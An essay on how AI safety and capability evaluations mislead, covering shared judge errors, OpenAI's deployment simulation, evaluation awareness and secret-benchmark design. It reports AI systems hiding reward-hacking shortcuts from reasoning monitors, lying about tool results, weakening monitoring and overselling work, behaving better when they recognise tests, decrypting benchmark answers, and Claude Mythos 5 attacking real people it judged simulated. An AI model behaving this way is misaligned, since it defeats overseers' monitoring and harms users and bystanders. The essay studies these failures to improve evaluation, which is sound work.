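People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so evaluators usually have a language model grade them. Suppose one judge grades three tests, for honesty, manipulation and dangerous advice, and that models A and B each misbehave in 10% of cases on every test. The judge detects 90% of A's faults but only 60% of B's, because B writes much as the judge does. The measured failure rate on each test is then 9% for A and 6% for B. The shared judge makes B look safer on all three tests, although the models are equally safe.

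Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions).

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public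 connection between the two.

More accurate models agreed on their mistakes even more often. Errors in MMLU, which Helm uses, may account for some of this. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are recorded as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded mistakes than of a weak one's. These errors can't explain the whole result, since 97.5% of model pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

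Kim and colleagues then had the most accurate model from each company act as a judge that accepted an answer only if it matched its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. This follows from how the judge decides, because it accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake and rejects a right answer when it is wrong itself. So

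judged accuracy = share both get right + *q* × share both get wrong,

where *q* is how often the two agree when both are wrong. The figures below are invented, apart from a *q* of 0.6, the average on Helm. The judge is right 80% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 77% |
| Only the judge right | 25% | 3% |
| Only the model right | 5% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 7% |
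| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 81% |

The judge's mistakes shrink a 30-point gap to 17 points. A second judge that made the same mistakes would give the same results, and the evaluator might take the agreement as confirmation that the figures are correct.

Language models used as judges normally decide whether an answer is good without comparing it with one of their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic arrangement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, so that Goel and colleagues could measure each model's real accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

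To measure similarity, they had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Similarity is 0 for models that agree no more than this and 1 for models that always agree. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly torn between the same two answers count as similar even if they end up choosing differently.

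Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had done better in multiple choice, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Better models should get higher marks and may also be more similar to good judges, so similarity and marks could be correlated even if judges did not favour models like themselves. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy did not explain. They caution that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also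 making it worse.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. If this trend continues, strong judges from rival companies will increasingly miss the same faults. Kohli's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, were already equivalent to only about two independent judges.

All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Whether a reply is manipulative is more a matter of opinion, and judges may share more or fewer errors on such questions. Neither study tested whether a judge misses faults that its own replies would have, though this seems likely.

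### OpenAI's second judge

Sheahan and Carroll knew that an OpenAI model might grade other OpenAI models leniently, since the company gives them similar policies and safeguards. They repeated the WildChat comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking of the 15 models. The rank correlation was 0.971, models moved by about half a place on average, and 5 of the 105 pairs changed order.

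This shows that the ranking didn't depend on the quirks of one model, but it does little to rule out favouritism, because o3 is also an OpenAI model. If both judges overlooked a third of the faults in OpenAI's replies and none in anyone else's, they would produce the same wrong ranking.

The comparison with Petri is a better check on favouritism. If the OpenAI judge had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, they should have ranked higher on WildChat than in Anthropic's audits, but hardly any models changed places. The comparison covers only 11 of the 15 models, and a ranking would not show a bias too small to change the order of any two models.

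A strong judge from another company would have been an improvement, though perhaps a smaller one than expected. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on Helm, while agreement rose by about 13 points when each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and the same difference in accuracy added 5. A rival's judge should remove any bias toward OpenAI's style and policies, but could leave many of the mistakes that strong models share. To find those, someone would have to read a sample of the replies, including some that every judge had passed.

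### Training against a safety signal

A developer can also damage several safety tests at once by training a model on the evidence those tests use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on that reasoning. The model in that run sometimes earned rewards by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly.

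According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions accurately reflect how many the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it concealed rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

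Reasoning with no sign of a shortcut had also become weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 10% of its solutions at the start, and never mentioned one it hadn't taken. The chance that a solution with no sign of a shortcut in its reasoning still contained one would then have risen from 1.2% at the start to 5% at the end.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as common at the end as at the start, so training on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run.

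The damage could extend well beyond tests for shortcuts. An evaluator might read the same reasoning to check whether a model is planning sabotage, hiding its uncertainty or behaving well because it has recognised a test. A model that has learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning could look better on all of these checks, so their results would agree but be wrong for the same reason. Google could tell what had happened because it also examined the solutions, which still showed traces of the shortcuts.

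Some models may be able to keep such thoughts out of their reasoning without such training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody outside Google knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

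## Test results compared with deployment

The most direct way to check a safety test is to compare its results with how the model behaves once people are using it. Outsiders can rarely do this because users' conversations are private. OpenAI can, and in June 2026 it published a method called Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave and compares the forecast with what happens after release.

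In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2. They take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grader (GPT-5, with written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour) then counts the replies that contain each kind. If it finds hate speech in 25 out of 100,000 replies, the forecast is the same rate. After the release, the same grader repeats the count on GPT-5.4's real replies.

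The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories, from hate speech to lying about what a tool had returned. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight, so those forecasts are weaker evidence.

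### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already had, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered nine categories across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

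Three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes concern extremist content. No model failed on any of the hard prompts on that topic, so the prompts predicted no change each time. In the other 10 cases of large change, the simulation was right 9 times and the hard prompts 7 times. The simulation's advantage on large changes therefore rests on few cases, although the hard prompts were never right about a large change when the simulation was wrong. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

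Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale. This overstates their accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives a correlation of about 0.87, almost the same as the simulation's. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5.

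The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
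| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation forecast. The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear compared with GPT-5.2's rate, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

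Common behaviours affect the average score most. The success on lying about tools and the failure on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains.

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes. But a no-change forecast is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in these categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories they will be.

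The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has a more encouraging record, but it covers only one known case. Calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these deployments, first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it detected the behaviour.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Let F be the forecast, which uses GPT-5.2's conversations, R the rate in this second simulation, and P the real rate. Then

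F / P = (F / R) × (R / P).

F and R come from the same model and software, so F/R measures the effect of the change in conversations. R and P come from the same model and users, so R/P measures the effect of the simulation software. The two errors can cancel, for instance if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

The change in conversations never caused an error much larger than a factor of 2.5. For calculator hacking, where the total error was a factor of 21, the software must therefore have caused an error of at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

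This is fairly encouraging for the method, since a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. A model that could do much more than its predecessor might attract very different requests, which would move F/R further from 1.

Real rates also vary during a single model's deployment, and for the median category this variation was larger than the change from that model to the next. OpenAI changes its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and other settings during a deployment, which may explain some of the variation. The variation limits how accurate a forecast of a single rate can be.

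### An error in both the forecast and the outcome

Comparing the forecast with real use doesn't check the grader, because the same grader produces both counts. Suppose an old model and a new one each deceive users in 100 replies out of 100,000. The grader catches 80 of the old model's deceptions but only 40 of the new one's, because the new model's reasoning reveals less. The simulation forecasts a fall from 80 to 40. After the release the grader counts 40, so the forecast looks perfect, although the new model deceives users as often as the old one did.

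This is the shared error described in the earlier sections, and more conversations would not reveal it. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, and they acknowledge that detecting strategic or deceptive behaviour often depends on whether the model's reasoning reveals its intentions. People would have to read some of the replies to catch such an error, as with the WildChat judges.

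OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of including even one case. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke such behaviour.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because their actions change things outside the conversation. A developer can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see whether it does damage. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's coding agent. When the simulator had little information, a detector that had to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the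 simulator had the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%. A figure of 50% would mean that the detector couldn't tell the sessions apart.

The detector was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have overlooked oddities that the simulator produced. The more convincing result is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in these simulations as in the real sessions, which shows that the simulation can reproduce a known model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for a new agent, GPT-5.5, but did not compare them with its behaviour after release.

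### Public conversations as a substitute

An outside auditor could run the same procedure on WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The agreement between WildChat and Petri results described in the last section was only between two tests, but OpenAI has also compared WildChat results with real use.

Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use them to find out roughly which problems are common, but not to choose confidently between two releases.

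Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. They report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If the prediction is 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 220.

The predictions were worst in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme cases probably inflate that multiple, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. But a separate statistical comparison also found significantly worse predictions for the six. WildChat's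 users mostly held short conversations without tools, so a model had few chances to lie about tools.

Even these results come from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in a dedicated coding product. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language model judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In SWE-chat, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously oversold their work in 1.8%. At Transluce the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%, so a forecast for Transluce based on the SWE-chat rates would have been far too high. The models and the work both differed, so it isn't clear what caused the gap.

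### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would with a real user. Simulated deployments should reduce this problem because their requests come from real users. To check this, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and decide whether it was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others will check or score its behaviour.

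| Source of conversations | Copy classifies it as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

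The simulation was close to real use and far from the alignment tests by all three measures. When the copy misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The copy identified nearly every ordinary test as a test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The original model may not have detected those clues while working. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming conversations, and nearly all of these came from one sabotage test that made up more than half the sample. In eight of the fifteen scheming tests, its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

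A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Someone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one of the highest figures in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 26.8%, because AISI used different tests from the ones in the table and considering the possibility is weaker than being convinced of it.

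These figures don't measure how much a test result misleads. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real cases. Model A recognises 96% of tests but behaves the same either way, so its tests correctly show 10%. Model B recognises only 30% of tests, but it never misbehaves in those and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so its tests show 7%. Only Model B's results are misleading, even though it recognises far fewer tests.

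In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a discussion of Mythos 5.2's safety report, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaving the same whether or not a test seems likely. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during an automated audit and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know both to correct the audit's results.

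*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models acted as agents in safety tests and in similar decisions from real use, where the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

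Telling these models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rate. The rate rose substantially when they were told the correct purpose of the test and fell substantially when they were told a wrong one.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. The experiment was two days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

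Researchers can also remove test awareness instead of increasing it. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes an experiment that deleted the parts of a model's reasoning that showed awareness of being tested. The model then behaved covertly more often. In that case awareness had made the model look safer, the opposite of what Hsu and Arnesen found for agents, so evaluators can't correct for awareness by always adjusting results in the same direction.

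It would also be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a simulation. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

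Evaluation awareness can also distort capability scores. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Success of that kind is very weak evidence of how well the model would research a user's question, which has no encrypted answer to find.

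### Paid freelance projects

METR's study of what maintainers would accept is one of the few capability studies that directly compare a benchmark's grading with the judgment of the people who would use the work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that someone has already paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's.

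The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Whether a company should use such an agent depends on the level of this score. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an attempt by the agent costs $20, and checking the result costs $50. The company tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if the result isn't good enough.

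| Agent's success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $558 |
| 21% | $465 |
| 41.3% | $364 |

At a score of 2.5%, trying the agent first costs more than going straight to the freelancer. It starts to save money at 14%. In just over a year, using the best agents in this example went from a waste of money to a saving of more than a quarter. The company still has to check every result, because well over half aren't good enough and the score doesn't show which ones. If the checker misses some of the bad ones, the saving shrinks or disappears.

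The rise is good evidence that AI has improved at work people pay for. If developers had only been teaching models to pass exams, the models would not have gained nearly 39 points on real projects. The rise is weaker evidence that training for other benchmarks caused the gain. The index is also a benchmark, so developers can train for it as they can for FrontierCode, and such training might not help a buyer whose work is very different from the projects in the index.

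Freelance projects are also more clearly defined than much ordinary work. A client usually writes a brief, provides the necessary files and expects a finished product. An office worker may have to work out what a manager meant, find the colleague who knows the answer, or notice that the task shouldn't be done at all.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI has also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades and were not part of any benchmark. In November 2026 AI proved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that month's announcement of a proof via Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but left his own account for later.

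A computer-checked proof of an open problem rules out most of the explanations for inflated scores. The model can't have memorised the proof, because no proof was known. A confident tone can't have misled a lenient grader either, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture, but that is manageable for a conjecture this well known.

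AI models' proofs of open problems show that at least some of their mathematical ability extends to research, which is a clear case of transfer beyond benchmarks. Before those proofs, it was reasonable to suspect that rising scores reflected familiarity with competition problems, because developers had trained and tested the models heavily on mathematics with known answers.

How far this carries over to other work is much less certain, partly because a proof checker makes failed attempts easy to discard. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. After 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of having found at least one, which the checker will identify. A company that received 5,000 market analyses, of which about five were any good, would have to pay someone to find the good ones. The same system would therefore be far more useful for finding proofs than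 for analysing markets. Famous proofs also come without a count of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

Developers can also train models on vast numbers of mathematics problems with automatic rewards. Success in mathematics fits the deep picture, in which one general ability improves everything, but it fits the contingent picture equally well, because developers had strong reasons to work on mathematics separately.

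### Results for the people doing the work

Tests that use mathematical proofs and freelance projects both measure the quality of a finished product. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that evaluators should measure what happens to the people who use AI. They collected 28 cases in which good test results didn't lead to good results in practice. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation.

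That system was not a language model, and the study dates from 2021. Mondal and Bhardwaj also set out to find failures, so we can't tell from their collection how often benchmark results fail to carry over. More usefully, they report that AI tools that help students finish a task often fail to improve what the students later remember or can apply.

Utility can be defined as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal, so its value depends on the baseline. Suppose an analyst writes 10 good reports a month before getting an AI assistant. Six months later, the analyst writes 15 a month with the assistant, but works at a rate of only 8 a month on days when it is unavailable. The assistant now adds 7 reports a month compared with working unaided, but the analyst's unaided output has fallen by 2 over the six months. An employer could measure both changes by occasionally having staff work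 without the assistant, which would also show how much the company had come to depend on it.

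## Evaluation designs that reduce the incentive to specialise

A product's effects on its users can be measured only after people have used it, so an evaluator who has to judge a model before release depends on tests. The evaluator can still decide how to write the tests, what to keep secret and how much of the results to publish. Those decisions also affect what developers train for.

### Keeping the task list secret

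In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task has a weight, μ, for how much it matters to society, and the evaluator wants the model to have the highest possible weighted average performance across all tasks. But the evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others. For instance, the developer's private tests may have revealed a safety problem unknown to the evaluator. Some tasks may be unknown to both.

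The evaluator first announces a scoring rule and a method for choosing the test tasks. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score, which is all the developer cares about.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer knows what will count. Truong and colleagues prove that no such set can guarantee the best outcome for society while the evaluator's list of tasks is incomplete. They take any model that isn't a top scorer on the published tasks and suppose the list omits one task on which that model does far better than every other. If that task matters enough, this model is the best one for society, but the developer has no reason to build it. This is a worst case, and a published test may do little harm if training for it also improves everything else.

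Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and tests the model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer has to guess what is on the list. If it assigns each task a probability π of being drawn, its best choice is the model with the highest π-weighted average performance. A developer that thinks the evaluator might test for the safety problem therefore has a reason to fix it, even if the evaluator has no such test. Keeping the list secret can thus get developers to work on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

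Reducing the incentive to specialise depends more on keeping the tasks secret than on choosing them at random. If the evaluator published a list of 100 tasks and drew one by lottery, the developer's expected score would be its average score across all 100, so it would have the same incentive as if the evaluator ran them all. Random choice can help by itself when a developer dislikes risk. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer says it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's results. A worker who dislikes risk responds by spreading effort across the tasks.

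Truong and colleagues also bound society's loss, meaning how much worse the developer's model is for society than the best possible one:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π)

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the developer's beliefs are from society's priorities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π across all tasks. It is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have no task in common.

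Suppose society gives office work a weight of 0.5, coding 0.3 and safety 0.2, while the developer expects 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and the loss is at most 4B · TV = 0.4B. If scores on a task can differ by 100 points, that is 40 points, which is a weak guarantee. The bound can be halved, because the loss can't exceed the sum, over all tasks, of μ − π multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. No score difference is larger than B, so the loss is at most 2B · TV, or 20 points here.

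Either way, the guarantee depends on what the developer believes the evaluator cares about, and nobody can measure those beliefs reliably. A developer convinced that the evaluator cares only about coding will specialise in coding, and a task that neither side knows about will get no attention.

### What developers learn over repeated rounds

A score from a single random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of its average is 20 points over four tasks and 4 points over 100 tasks. Evaluators therefore want to use many tasks in each round. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round, so it learns more about the list when evaluators use more tasks.

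Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with the right priorities and gradually shifts towards the tasks it has seen. After the evaluator has revealed m tasks out of a total of F, the tasks seen have a weight of m/(m + F) in the developer's beliefs. The distance from society's priorities can't be larger than that weight, so

loss ≤ 4Bm / (m + F).

The table shows the bound for F = 1,000 and an evaluator that reveals ten tasks a week.

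| Weeks | Tasks revealed | Largest possible loss according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04B |
| 4 | 40 | 0.15B |
| 12 | 120 | 0.43B |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01B |

The bound becomes useless in week 34, when m passes F/3, because no loss can exceed B anyway. With the tighter factor of 2, this takes 100 weeks. In both cases, the real loss may be much smaller than the bound.

In the long run, leakage does harm only to the extent that the evaluator's list is biased, because a developer that learns a list matching society's priorities has learned those priorities. An evaluator can therefore also protect itself by improving the list. In the correction that Truong and colleagues model, the evaluator finds a gap in each round, perhaps from users' complaints, and moves a share ρ of the list's weight towards tasks near that gap. Their bound on the loss from the original bias is multiplied by 1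 − ρ each round. With ρ = 0.1, about 12% of it is left after 20 rounds, plus a remainder that depends on how well the corrections fit what society needs. Writing new questions of the same kinds as before doesn't reduce the bias.

They tested these ideas in a simulation based on the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. They used the answers to estimate which of eight skills each question requires, and then simulated a developer dividing a fixed budget among the skills. The evaluator knew only 90 of 400 tasks, and four of the skills weren't needed for any of those 90. However many of the 90 it published, the outcome stayed well short of the best one for society. When the test was a secret random task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own came close to the best outcome. The benefit shrank when the developer knew about fewer skills.

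Total loss over 200 rounds ranged from less than 0.09 to more than 7.8, depending on how many tasks the evaluator revealed and how fast it corrected its list. Revealing many tasks and correcting slowly was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks work this way by default. The formula they derived for how many tasks to use per round needs more work. It gave about 10 in a case where 3 was best, and about 12 in a case where 34 was best, although many other numbers were nearly as good in the second case.

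The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the mathematics but shows little about real companies. The simulation also assumes that improving one skill leaves less effort for the others, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work. If one general ability drives most scores, secrecy helps less. Real evaluators may also be slow to correct their lists of benchmarks. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public suite from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds every year.

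### Limiting what each score reveals

An evaluator can also limit how much developers learn from their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule for competitions in which teams submit many entries. If an entry beats its team's best published score by more than a fixed step, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps the old score. With a step of one point and a best score of 70, an entry that scores 70.9 still shows as 70, and one that scores 71.4 shows as 71.

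This stops a team from learning from tiny score differences, which the random-answer attack described earlier relies on. A score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, however many entries the team submits, so the leaderboard reveals little about the hidden answers. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker with *k* entries and *n* test questions can inflate its score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error grows no faster than ∛(log(*kn*)/*n*). On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 100 entries to 10,000 therefore multiplies the possible inflation on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 11%.

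The Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own step size to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer that tests 27 private variants and gets a separate score for each has much the same advantage as one with 27 accounts.

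Benchmarks that report many scores have another weakness. An overall record can improve only a limited number of times, but buyers who care mostly about coding will have a different leader from those who care mostly about safety, so many more entries can count as the best so far. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with one overall score, the number of test questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. If users can weight the criteria however they like, it can grow with the square root instead, even with a modest number of criteria.

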